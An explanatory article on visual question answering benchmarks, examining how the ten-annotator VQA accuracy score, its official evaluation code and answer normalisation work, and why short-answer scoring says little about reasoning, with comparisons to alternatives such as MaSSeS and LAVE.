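# Why short-answer scoring in visual question answering does not measure reasoning

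## Visual question answering and what its benchmarks were meant to test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A system receives a photograph and a question such as "How many bikes are there?" and must reply, usually in a word or two. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared AI systems on this task using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with an answer key and a rule for scoring replies. The usual score depends only on the short answer, not on how the system reached it.

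*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that set this pattern. It was a response to image captioning, a then-popular task in which a system writes a sentence describing a picture. Captioning systems could already produce passable sentences from a rough sense of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow one another, and nobody had a reliable automatic way to grade the results. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a task that drew on several kinds of knowledge and had a clear numerical measure of progress, and questions about images seemed to offer both. They also had practical uses in mind, such as letting a visually impaired person ask about their surroundings or an intelligence analyst query a picture.

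Agrawal and colleagues give "What is the mustache made of?" as an example of a question that general knowledge cannot settle, since mustaches are normally hair and only the picture shows what this one is made of. They list "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" under commonsense reasoning. Someone looking at the photograph might check for glasses, recall why people wear them, and answer "no". For the same pizza, they count "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" as fine-grained recognition and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" as reasoning from a knowledge base, although the answer to the second is just yes or no.

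### How the 2015 dataset came about

Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection whose makers had looked for pictures with several objects in a rich context. They added 50,000 clip-art scenes, which people assembled from 20 paper-doll human figures, 31 animals and over 100 objects. The clip art was meant to let researchers study the high-level reasoning in the task without first getting a noisy image recogniser to work. So the designers already thought of seeing and reasoning as separable, and they wanted to attract people to the reasoning.

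The questions came from workers paid for small tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. In pilot runs, the designers asked workers for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble with, and the robot version produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could name and locate every object in the picture, recognise the scene, read people's expressions and poses, and identify properties such as colour and texture. Workers had to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer by looking at the image, but not without the image. Three workers each wrote a question for every picture, and the later ones saw the earlier questions with a note that the robot already knew those answers. This produced about 760,000 questions.

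Taken literally, that brief excludes many questions, including any about colour, because a robot that already knows the colour of every object cannot be stumped by one. Yet in Agrawal and colleagues' own breakdown, about one question in eleven opens with "What color", and another one in ten opens with "How many". The brief is good evidence of what the designers wanted to test, but much weaker evidence of what they collected.

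Ten workers answered each question, none of whom had written it. The designers told them to answer matter-of-factly, without opinion, in "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Workers also marked whether they thought their answer was correct. The designers wanted ten answers because a question can have several good ones ("white", "tan" and "off-white" might all describe the same wall) and because people sometimes flatly disagree.

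For the photographs, 89.32% of answers were one word, 6.91% were two words and 2.74% were three. Just over 38% of the questions were answered "yes" or "no" (occasionally "maybe"), and about 12% were answered with a number. The answers still had a long tail, with 23,234 different one-word answers.

### Easy to grade, hard to reach

Agrawal and colleagues argued that these short answers make automatic scoring feasible. A program can compare one word with another, whereas grading a whole caption was a research problem and to a fair extent still is. They also warned that brevity does not make the problem easy, because the questions typically take complex reasoning to arrive at what they called "deceptively simple answers".

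Short answers are easy to grade because they leave out everything except the last word or two, including the reasoning the benchmarks were meant to test. A score can still carry information about that reasoning, but only if the questions require it and systems have no easier way to reach the same answer. Easy grading doesn't guarantee either condition.

The designers gathered some evidence that the questions need reasoning by showing 10,000 of them to ten workers each and asking whether answering took common sense. At least three of the ten said yes for 47.43% of the questions, but at least six did for only 18.14%. Workers also guessed the youngest age at which a person could answer. They chose toddler age for 15.3% of the questions, five to eight for 39.7%, and eighteen or older for only 5.5%. Agrawal and colleagues noted that these are perceptions of difficulty, not measurements of it.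 A question could also be hard for reasons other than common sense, so the survey doesn't refute the claim that the questions typically need reasoning, but it gives that claim little support.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the aim of visual question answering but doubted that its questions achieve it. The maintainers of the dataset's website, VQA, still describe the questions as requiring an understanding of vision, language and commonsense knowledge. The project won the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, a computer vision award, for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of AI evaluation, place the task at the point where the field moved beyond recognising objects towards testing comprehension. But Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, wrote that many questions in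 the existing datasets rarely needed much beyond object recognition. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, made a similar criticism, writing that the task is meant to be a testbed for models that reason jointly over images and language, but that answering correctly often takes only limited reasoning.

### Perception questions and reasoning questions

How much of the dataset tests reasoning depends on which questions count as reasoning questions. Later work often uses the distinction that Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues drew in *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020) while building VQA-introspect, a dataset that links harder questions to simpler ones about the same image.

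They define a perception question as one that a person can answer by detecting what is visible: whether something exists, its physical properties, its position relative to other things, the text on a sign, the number of objects, or a simple activity. Answering it takes at most one hop of reasoning and no general knowledge beyond what the image shows. An example is "What color is the banana?" A reasoning question is any other question that requires combining perception with prior knowledge, logic or both. An example is "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", because the viewer has to find the banana, see its colour, and know how colour relates to ripeness.

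A perception question is not necessarily easier than a reasoning question. Counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object in an image is purely perception by Selvaraju and colleagues' definition, yet it is arguably harder than judging a banana. They also admit that a hard line between the two categories simplifies a continuum. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, sort twelve kinds of multimodal task into the same two categories, but they class spatial tasks as reasoning, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues treat spatial relationships as perception. Jin and colleagues also class questions that need outside knowledge as perception, which is nearly the reverse of the banana example. The meaning of a claim that a model is good at "visual reasoning" therefore depends a good deal on whose categories the speaker is using.

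Using their definition, Selvaraju and colleagues estimated the share of reasoning questions in the VQA dataset. They noticed that most perception questions follow recognisable patterns, so they wrote rules to filter them out, such as dropping any question that starts with "How many" or contains the word "color". About 18% of the dataset remained. For 89.25% of these questions, at least two out of three trained workers agreed that the question called for reasoning. The researchers then removed questions whose answers were in dispute, keeping a yes/no question only if at least eight of the ten original answerers agreed and any other question only if at least five did. This left about 13% of the dataset.

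Neither figure is exactly the share of VQA questions that need reasoning. The last filter removed ambiguous questions, which may still need plenty of reasoning. Multiplying 18% by the workers' agreement rate gives about 16%, so the ambiguity filter probably accounts for more than half of the drop to 13%.

The rules also exclude too many questions. One drops every question that starts with "What is the", including the one about the mustache. Another drops questions that start with "Does" and contain "have", including the one about 20/20 vision, which looks like a reasoning question by Selvaraju and colleagues' own definition. They describe their set as precise but not exhaustive, which seems right, so the true share of reasoning questions is probably somewhat higher than 18%. It would have to be nearly three times that to reach half of the dataset.

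### Three kinds of answer key

A benchmark needs something to compare replies with, and designers have settled on a few formats.

The simplest answer key stores one answer per question, as in Hudson and Manning's GQA. Its questions come from a program that starts with a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. The program fills in sentence patterns from the graph, so it can produce "What color is the apple on the white table?" and read the answer off the same graph. Each question also comes with a list of the steps needed to answer it: find the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it, report the color. The benchmark therefore stores a version of the intended reasoning, but plain accuracy checks only whether the final answer matches. Hudson and Manning knew this and proposed extra measures alongside accuracy. A single stored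 answer also limits what designers can ask. The GQA program avoids questions such as "What is on the table?" because several answers might be correct and the key holds only one.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) still used this format in *HumanSightBench*. They collected 2,876 questions about things that people see easily, each with one verified short answer, and kept a question only if three people independently got it right. They replaced string comparison with an AI judge that decides whether the system's final answer means the same as the stored one.

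Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording, since the system only has to pick an option. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of questions from many academic disciplines, gives up to ten options per question. The standard MMMU usually gives four, and a blind guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. The 2015 VQA dataset also had a multiple-choice version, with 18 candidates per question. Agrawal and colleagues collected plausible wrong answers for it by asking three people to answer each question without seeing the picture.

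The third format, and the one most closely tied to VQA, keeps all ten human answers as the key and gives a reply credit according to how many of the ten people gave it. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, which documents the scoring, this is meant to make the score robust to differences in how people phrase an answer. TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, also has ten reference answers per question. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces string comparison in TextVQA and several document and chart benchmarks back to the 2015 design. The newer benchmarks relax the comparison, for example by tolerating small numerical errors, but the output string still determines the score.

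### Systems that write out their steps

Scoring only the answer suited the systems of 2015. The models that Agrawal and colleagues tested chose each reply from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. They could not explain their replies, so scoring the answer alone ignored very little.

Most current systems are vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and produce text. According to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a typical one has an encoder that turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, a language model that reads and writes text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the image vectors as it writes. The model can reply with a single word or a paragraph.

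A model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, and researchers usually call this text a chain of thought. Jin and colleagues describe two ways of posing the same question. Under direct answering, the prompt tells the model to answer straight away, and the model outputs only the answer. Under chain of thought, the prompt tells the model to think first, and the model outputs a long text followed by the answer. Some models need no such prompt because their developers have trained them to write the steps. One example is Qwen3-VL-Thinking, one of the models in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). It learned to write the steps through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs, and it places them between special markers so that a program can separate them from the answer.

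Short-answer benchmarks generally separate a model's answer from its reasoning. The AI judge in HumanSightBench disregards explanations and reasoning traces, so a model that writes two pages about the eggs in a tray and concludes there are 30 gets the same mark as one that replies only "30".

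## How the ten-annotator score is computed

Agrawal and colleagues printed the rule for scoring a reply against the ten human answers as:

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

A reply earns a third of a point if it is identical to one of the ten annotators' answers, two thirds if it matches two, and the full point if it matches three or more. A system's score on the benchmark is its average over all questions.

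Many textbooks and papers, including Vo's, print this version. The official evaluation code computes a slightly different score, which Agrawal and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

To measure people on the same scale, the designers scored each annotator against the other nine and averaged the results to get the human agreement score. A system compared with all ten annotators would have one more chance of a match than a person has. To remove that advantage, the code scores the system's reply against each of the ten possible sets of nine annotators and averages the results. Human and machine scores are comparable in the sense that an eleventh person who answered the questions independently would have the same expected score as one of the original ten.

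Suppose n of the ten annotators gave the reply. In n of the ten rounds, the person left out is one of them, so n − 1 matches remain. In the other 10 − n rounds, all n matches remain. The average is therefore:

score(n) = (n/10) · min((n − 1)/3, 1) + ((10 − n)/10) · min(n/3, 1)

For n = 3, three rounds have two matches and score 2/3 each, and seven rounds have three matches and score 1 each. The total is 9 points over ten rounds, for an average of 0.9.

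| Annotators who gave the answer | min(n/3, 1) | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

The official rule simplifies to min(0.3n, 1), where n is the number of annotators who gave the answer. An answer that three annotators gave therefore scores 0.9, and full credit requires four.

The two versions are easy to confuse, though they never differ by more than 0.1 on a question. If eight people answer "yes" and two answer "no", the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) gives "no" a score of 0.67, while the official code gives it 0.6. *StaR-KVQA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also gives only the simple formula for its results on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions need outside knowledge. The choice of version could matter when two systems are a percentage point apart.

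### Cleaning up the strings

Two answers match only if they are the same string of characters, so the code tidies them first. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists these steps:

1. Make all letters lower case.
2. Remove full stops, except in decimals.
3. Turn number words into digits.
4. Remove the articles "a", "an" and "the".
5. Restore missing apostrophes in contractions, so that "dont" becomes "don't".
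6. Replace all other punctuation with a space, apart from apostrophes, which mark possessives, and colons, which often appear in times. A comma between digits disappears without leaving a space, so "100,978" becomes "100978".

Two public copies of the evaluation code, *vqaEval.py* and a version that Salesforce released under the author name aagrawal (2022), use the same logic, which differs from this list in several ways. The code processes punctuation other than full stops first, then full stops, case, number words, articles and contractions. The order occasionally affects the result. In the listed order, the article step would leave "a/c" (air conditioning) unchanged because it is still one word. The code first splits it into "a c", then removes the "a" as an article, leaving "c".

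The code also replaces less than you would expect from the list. The 21 punctuation marks it looks for don't include the dollar or percent sign, so "$5" doesn't match "5". It converts number words only up to ten, so "eleven" doesn't match "11". It also converts "none" to "0", which makes more sense for "How many dogs are there?" than for "What is on the table?"

A bigger discrepancy is in how the code cleans the annotators' answers. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that all responses go through the clean-up, but the code applies every step only to the system's reply. The annotators' answers get just the punctuation step, and only if the ten are not all identical. Suppose all ten annotators typed "t-shirt" and the system replies "t-shirt". The code turns the reply into "t shirt", leaves the ten answers as they are, finds no match and gives a score of zero. If one annotator had typed "shirt" instead,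 the code would also have changed the other nine answers to "t shirt", and the same reply would have earned full credit.

This causes no harm if the designers cleaned the stored answers before releasing them, so the code alone can't show how often the problem occurs. Facebook's *m4c evaluator*, which scores replies on TextVQA, avoids the problem by running the full clean-up on both the reply and the stored answers. It then averages over sets of nine answers in the same way.

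### Why the comparison is so strict

Even after the clean-up, "happy" and "joyful" are different answers. Agrawal and colleagues considered softer comparisons and rejected them.

One candidate was Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. A scorer could use this closeness to give partial credit for near misses. But Word2Vec also puts "left" and "right" close together, because they occur in much the same contexts, so on a question about position the scorer could give partial credit for "left" when the correct answer is "right".

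BLEU and ROUGE, the other candidates, score a text by counting the words and word sequences it shares with a reference text. Agrawal and colleagues considered them reliable only for sentences of several words. Most VQA answers are a single word, so there are no sequences to compare, and counting shared words is the same as exact matching. Both metrics had also correlated poorly with human judgments of image captions.

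The argument against using BLEU and ROUGE for one-word answers is close to decisive. The argument against Word2Vec is weaker, because although a soft comparison would sometimes be too generous, exact matching is sometimes too harsh. Agrawal and colleagues accepted that their strict matching ignores synonyms and plurals, and said that detecting synonyms automatically is difficult because the right level of detail varies between questions. Collecting ten answers partly makes up for this, since "happy" and "joyful" both earn credit if annotators typed both. But a good answer that none of the ten typed still scores zero.

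### A worked example

Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, discuss a picture with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four of the ten annotators answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife", and one gave another answer. The official score is 1 for "diced", 0.6 for "cubed" or "squares", 0.3 for "with knife" and 0 for any answer that no annotator gave.

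The clean-up lets some variants match. "Diced." becomes "diced" and scores 1, and "with a knife" becomes "with knife" and scores 0.3. "They are diced" scores 0 because the whole string has to match. Researchers therefore often tell vision-language models to answer briefly. For example, *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) prompts its model to answer TextVQA and OK-VQA questions with a single word or phrase.

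On the same question, each annotator who said "diced" matches three of the other nine and scores 1. Each of the four who said "cubed" or "squares" matches one other annotator and scores a third. The other two score 0. The annotators average about 0.53, while a system that answers "diced" scores 1. A system can therefore beat the human agreement score by choosing the most popular wording, without seeing anything in the picture that people missed.

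### Majority votes and single keys

The ten-annotator score can give a minority answer full credit, although people sometimes describe it as a majority vote. If six annotators say "no" and four say "yes", both answers earn full credit. Jolly and colleagues show a question on which "yes" scores 100% although more people said "no". With a seven-to-three split, the minority answer still earns 90%.

The table compares the official score with simpler rules, for three of the answers about the vegetables and for a "yes" on a question that split the annotators six to four.

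| Rule | "diced" (4 of 10) | "cubed" (2 of 10) | "with knife" (1 of 10) | "yes" (4 of 10, against 6 for "no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official ten-annotator score | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Strict majority (6 or more) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One key: the most common answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 3 annotators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any annotator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under a strict majority rule, no answer to the vegetable question would be correct, since none has more than half of the votes. The two rules can also give different totals. The 2016 survey considers a system that answers "yes" to every yes/no question in the VQA dataset. "Yes" is the majority answer to 58% of them, so the system would get about 58% under majority scoring, but it gets 71% under the ten-annotator score.

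Exact match with one stored answer, as in GQA, is stricter about wording, since "cubed" scores zero if the key is "diced". It can be especially hard on a capable system that answers in its own words. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) used the most common of the ten answers as the only key for VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Of 20 GPT-4o replies that this key had marked wrong, 12 were valid, compared with 5 of 20 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3 of 20 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The latter two models tended to give shorter, simpler replies, closer to what the annotators had typed. The samples are small, and the researchers picked cases that had distorted their results, so these numbers don't give the key's overall error rate. They do suggest that some of the apparent gap between models comes from how they phrase their answers.

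Researchers use the other two rules in the table when they need to mark each reply right or wrong. Zheng and Zhu require three matching annotators on TextVQA but only one on OK-VQA. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports the official score for TextVQA but counts a question as solved if its score passes 0.5, which takes two matching annotators. *vqaEval.py* also writes a file that marks a question as true if its score is above zero, so one annotator is enough. Depending on the paper, a "correct" reply on the same kind of ten-answer key may need one, two, three or four matching annotators.

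### The best strategy is to predict what people will type

An answer's official score never falls as more annotators give that answer, so the most common answer always earns the highest score available on a question. Other answers may tie with it. A system can therefore maximize its score by predicting the string the annotators typed most often.

A system has to predict the counts. If each annotator independently types a given string with probability p, the string's expected score rises with p, so the best reply is again the string that people are most likely to type. The cap changes this a little when it is uncertain what the picture shows, because it can favour a string that several people are certain to type over one with more expected votes. For example, if one string is certain to have four votes and another has a 70% chance of all ten votes and otherwise has none, the second has more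 votes on average (seven against four), but the first has the higher expected score (1 against 0.7).

The formula does not take into account the image or whether an answer is true. If eight annotators misread a street sign and two read it correctly, the misreading scores 1 and the correct reading scores 0.6. The annotators are usually right, so predicting their answers is much the same as answering correctly, except in the choice of words.

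Some systems are built to match the annotators' wording. The 2015 models that chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers could not produce any others, though that list covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (2026) similarly trains a model on OK-VQA using only the most common answer to each question as the target, so "dog", "a dog", "dog", "puppy" and "dog" become "dog". It then drops every question whose target is not among the 500 most frequent, which leaves 3,144 training questions.

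The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for three of Google's models on VQA v2, the 2017 successor to the original dataset, which also has ten answers per question. Before fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, the smallest model (4 billion parameters) scored 63.9 and the largest (27 billion) scored 72.9. After fine-tuning, they scored 84.1 and 85.1, so the gap between them shrank from nine points to one. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to recognise more in the images, but a good part of the gain probably came from learning how the annotators phrase things. Both fine-tuned scores are above the 83.30% human agreement score that Agrawal and colleagues measured on the original photographs, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

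A model can score below 100% even if it always gives the annotators' most common answer. The 2016 survey lists ten answers to "Where is the dog?" for an image of a dog eating on the floor. Two people wrote "on floor", and the other eight each gave a different answer, including "floor", "inside", "by his food" and "feeding station". The best possible reply, "on floor", earns 0.6, and each of the others earns 0.3. No reply can earn full credit unless at least four annotators gave it, so the maximum score on a dataset depends on how often its annotators agree. Jolly and colleagues would remove this limit by dividing a reply's count by the count of the most common answer.

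### Where the score is still in use

The ten-annotator score spread beyond the original dataset. TextVQA uses it, and Vo lists OK-VQA and VizWiz as benchmarks with similar scoring. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, uses the score as its primary metric for VQA v2 and also reports exact match against the available answers.

Developers still reported scores on these benchmarks for new models in 2025. The Gemma 3 report gives scores for VQA v2, TextVQA and OK-VQA, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a December report on a related family of models, gives scores for VQA v2 and TextVQA. By July 2026 this had changed, at least for Google's main open models. The main table of vision results in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes none of the three. It covers MMMU-Pro, a mathematics benchmark, a medical benchmark and two benchmarks about documents and infographics.

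The older benchmarks remain common in research that compares versions of a model because they are familiar and easy to run. *Mostly Text, Smart Visuals* (2026), which shrinks vision-language models by removing some of their weights, tests the smaller models on OK-VQA, TextVQA and VizWiz. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) includes TextVQA and GQA in a large set of tests.

Papers don't always make clear which scoring rule they used. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) lists the scoring method for VQA v2, TextVQA and GQA as "Exact match", although only GQA has a single stored answer. It also categorizes VQA v2 and GQA as "Visual Reasoning", which the scoring rule does not justify.

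## What the score does about disagreement between annotators

Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers per question partly so that a system's score would not depend on one person's choice of words. This addresses reliability, the degree to which a score stays the same when irrelevant things change, such as who answered. A reliable score can still be misleading, because whether it measures reasoning is a question of validity and needs a separate argument.

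The ten-annotator score is not very reliable on a single question. Suppose 30% of all possible annotators would call a wall "tan". With a new set of ten annotators, "tan" would earn full credit about 35% of the time, and 0.3 or nothing about 15% of the time. This random variation mostly cancels out over a whole benchmark. If the score on each question typically moved by 0.3 when the annotators changed, the average over 5,000 questions would move by only about 0.004. Disagreements that recur on the same kinds of question, no matter who answers, are more serious because they don't cancel out.

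### Why ten people give different answers

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) covers nearly 45,000 questions whose ten answers were not all identical, two thirds from VizWiz and the rest from VQA v2. Five crowd workers looked at each question with its image and answers, and ticked all that applied from a list of nine reasons why answers might differ.

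A reason counted only if at least two of the five workers ticked it. By that rule, ambiguity helped explain the disagreement on 81.3% of the questions. Synonyms ("round" and "circular") and different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") were each a reason for roughly 70%, and careless answers to simple questions for only about 1%. The two datasets differed mainly in difficulty and picture quality. Workers blamed a poor image for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions, which blind people asked about their own photographs, but for only 2.6% of the VQA v2 questions.

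The figure for ambiguity may be too high. The workers could see the ten different answers, which could make almost any question look ambiguous, and the three most common reasons for disagreement usually occurred together. The low figure for carelessness is more convincing, and it means that checking annotators' work more strictly would remove very little of the disagreement.

The official score does not distinguish between these causes, since it only counts identical strings. An answer needs four of the ten votes for full credit, so at most two answers to a question can earn it. How well the rule handles a disagreement therefore depends mostly on how many ways the answers split.

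Differences in wording often split annotators between two answers. When six annotators typed "refrigerator" and four typed "fridge", both answers earned full credit. The rule works less well when answers also vary in detail. In an example from Jolly and colleagues, five people answered "hot dogs", two answered "hot dog", and the other three also mentioned fries or onion rings. "Hot dog" earns only 0.6, even though it is essentially correct.

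Ambiguous questions can draw many more answers. "Where are the baby elephants?" drew answers including "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", all apparently true. A subjective question such as "Does this picture look scary?" usually has only two answers, and if annotators split six to four, both earn full credit. That seems right for a matter of opinion, but the rule also gives both answers full credit when annotators split the same way on a question of fact, where one answer is wrong.

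A single careless answer does little harm. The other nine votes still give the right answer full credit, and a system that repeats the mistake earns 0.3. But if four or more annotators make the same mistake, a system that repeats it earns full credit.

### How much people agree

Agrawal and colleagues measured a human agreement score on the photographs of 83.30% overall, 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on number questions and 72.67% on all others. The average question had 2.70 distinct answers. On the clip-art scenes, the score for number questions was higher, at 95.04%, probably because those scenes have fewer things to count.

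Complete agreement is much rarer than these scores suggest. According to Jolly and colleagues, all ten annotators gave the same answer to 35% of the questions in the original dataset (VQA 1.0) and 33% in VQA v2, but only 3% in VizWiz. For the original photographs, Gurari and Grauman (2016) reported in *Visual Question* that all ten people agreed on 54% of yes/no questions, 35% of number questions and 22% of the others.

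On yes/no questions, the human agreement score is nearly useless as a measure of agreement, because a person needs only three matches among the other nine for full marks. This is how the score can be 95.77% when annotators were unanimous on only 54% of questions. If ten people split six to four, everyone has at least three matches and the score is 100%. Even ten people tossing coins would average about 96.3%, slightly more than the real annotators did. The annotators did agree far more than coin-tossers would, but the difference shows up in the rate of unanimity, which would be about 0.2% for coin-tossers.

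### Questions that ask for reasons

Agrawal and colleagues also reported scores by the question's opening words. The table shows six of these question types, with the scores of people and of a simple 2015 model that used both the question and the image. The last column gives the average share of workers who thought a question of that type needs common sense.

| Question opens with | Share of questions | Human score | Model score | Needs common sense |
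|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the" | 10.16% | 95.67% | 69.87% | 30.30% |
| "What color" | 8.98% | 86.06% | 43.53% | 13.22% |
| "How many" | 10.28% | 86.32% | 40.33% | 15.93% |
| "What is" | 13.84% | 73.68% | 34.28% | 27.52% |
| "Where" | 2.90% | 43.56% | 23.49% | 36.51% |
| "Why" | 1.20% | 21.50% | 13.94% | 73.56% |

People score 95.67% on "is the" questions and 21.50% on "why" questions. The 21.50% means that a person's explanation matched, on average, fewer than one (about 0.65) of the other nine, counting at most three matches. The annotators saw the same picture and presumably understood it about equally well, but people rarely word an explanation identically, so the scoring rule works worst on questions that ask for reasons.

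"Why" questions also have by far the highest common-sense rating of any type Agrawal and colleagues list. "Is this" questions have the next highest, at 45.32%, yet people score 95.43% on them. So needing common sense doesn't by itself make a question hard to score. The difficulty depends on whether the answer fits into one or two standard words, and an answer that does generally leaves out the reason.

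The rule also shrinks the differences between systems on "why" questions. The simple model trailed people by more than 42 points on colour questions but by fewer than 8 on "why" questions. The smaller gap is much more likely to reflect the scoring than any ability to explain.

None of this has much effect on the total. Even if people had scored 100% on every "why" question, the overall human score would have risen by less than one point.

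Gurari and Grauman found that a program can predict much of the disagreement in advance. They trained a classifier on 248,349 questions to predict whether at least nine of ten people would give the same answer, using the first two words of the question, its length, and an estimate of how many prominent objects the image contains. Question features predicted agreement better than image features, and adding the image helped only on number questions. The classifier's most confident predictions included agreement on "what room" questions and disagreement on "why" questions. To save money, they proposed collecting extra answers only where people were likely to differ, which cut the number of answers needed by about a fifth. For scoring, the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the form of the question, so choosing annotators carefully can't remove it.

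*Tackling VQA with Pretrained Foundation Models without Further Training* (Tan and Shen, 2023) describes how sensible answers scored zero when a system wrote its own answers instead of choosing them from a list. "To keep warm" and "it is cold outside" are both sensible answers to "why are the people wearing hats?", but neither matched any of the ten stored answers, so both scored zero. A list of synonyms would not have helped, because one answer gives a purpose and the other a cause, and a reader has to know how cold, hats and warmth are related to see that they amount to the same explanation.

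### Giving credit for similar answers

Attempts to credit near misses are older than the VQA dataset. In 2014, Malinowski and Fritz proposed WUPS, which measures how close two words are in a taxonomy, a tree of concepts in which "carton" and "box" are near each other. The strict version accepts a reply if its similarity to the stored answer exceeds 0.9. Later versions handle several stored answers by averaging the similarities or taking the best match. Jolly and colleagues note that the tree gives unrelated words too high a similarity, such as 0.4 for "raven" and "writing desk", and that it can't handle phrases.

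Their own proposal, MaSSeS, has three components:

1. The majority component divides the votes for the system's reply by the votes for the most common answer. The most common answer therefore always earns 1, even if only two people gave it.
2. The subjectivity component measures how concentrated the ten answers are, whatever the system replied. It is 1 if all ten are identical and 0 if all ten differ. The formula uses the Wasserstein distance (the least work needed to turn one distribution into another), but in all the examples that Jolly and colleagues print, the result equals the votes for the top answer minus one, divided by nine.
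3. The semantic-similarity component first represents each answer as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It merges the answers that lie close enough to the average of all of them, and then recalculates the concentration.

The final score is the majority component, recalculated after merging, times the semantic-similarity component. In the hot dog example, if the system replies "hot dog", the majority component before merging is 2/5, or 0.4, and the subjectivity component is (5 − 1)/9, or 0.44. All five variants are close enough in meaning to merge, so the reply's group then has all ten votes. The recalculated majority component is 10/10 and the semantic-similarity component is (10 − 1)/9, so the final score is 1, compared with an official score of 0.6.

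MaSSeS clearly does better on that example, but it has two problems that look serious. The first is that systems lose credit when annotators disagree. In one VizWiz example, six people answered "white" and four gave shades of green. "White", the best available reply, scores only 0.55. The highest score any system could get is thus the average of the semantic-similarity component. Under the strict merging threshold, that average is 0.786 on VQA 1.0 and 0.541 on VizWiz. Jolly and colleagues had criticised the official score because even a perfect system can't reach 100%, and multiplying by this component brings back the same fault.

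The second problem is that the looser threshold can merge opposite answers. It raises the semantic-similarity component to 1 on a question that had split people between "yes" and "no", which can happen only if the two answers merge. Either answer would then earn full marks. Agrawal and colleagues rejected Word2Vec for much the same reason, because it puts "left" close to "right".

Jolly and colleagues trained a standard model on each dataset and scored it with both the official metric and MaSSeS. On VQA 1.0, the model's official score was 0.542, compared with 0.458 under the strict version of MaSSeS and 0.567 under the looser one. On VizWiz, its official score was 0.448, compared with 0.227 and 0.292 under MaSSeS. The drop on VizWiz mostly reflects disagreement among its annotators. Jolly and colleagues support the metric with examples and comparisons like these, but they didn't test whether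 it agrees with people's judgments of the replies.

### Letting a language model judge

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) ran that test in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. Their metric, LAVE, uses a language model to judge whether a reply is correct given the stored answers.

The prompt describes the task, shows eight worked examples, and then gives the question, the stored answers and the system's reply. To reduce noise, it omits stored answers with less than a quarter of the votes of the most common one. The judge writes a short rationale and then a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge never sees the image. Adding a written description of the image barely changed the results, and in a hand check of 100 examples, Mañas and colleagues needed the picture to judge only 12.

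The test of LAVE used answers to about 22,100 questions from four systems on three datasets. Five people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows how closely several scoring rules matched those judgments, as a rank correlation multiplied by 100. A value of 100 would mean the rule and the people put the answers in the same order.

| Scoring rule | All questions | Yes/no | Other |
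|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 60.1 | 91.4 | 56.6 |
| VQA accuracy with credit for similar spelling | 63.9 | 89.6 | 59.3 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 31.5 | 75.8 | 28.9 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 63.2 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 88.4 | 65.7 |

The best version of LAVE beats VQA accuracy by almost nine points overall, but exact matching is still better on yes/no questions. Mañas and colleagues found that 38% of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among their stored answers, which led the judge to make mistakes.

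LAVE's advantage also depends on the system being graded. It is large for systems that write their own answers, such as BLIP-2, and largest when the dataset has only one stored answer per question. On such a dataset, the correlation for BLIP-2 rose from 41.2 to 60.2. On the other two datasets, the advantage disappears for BLIP, an older system that more often gave wrong answers. Exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, but a language model accepts some of them, as when GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

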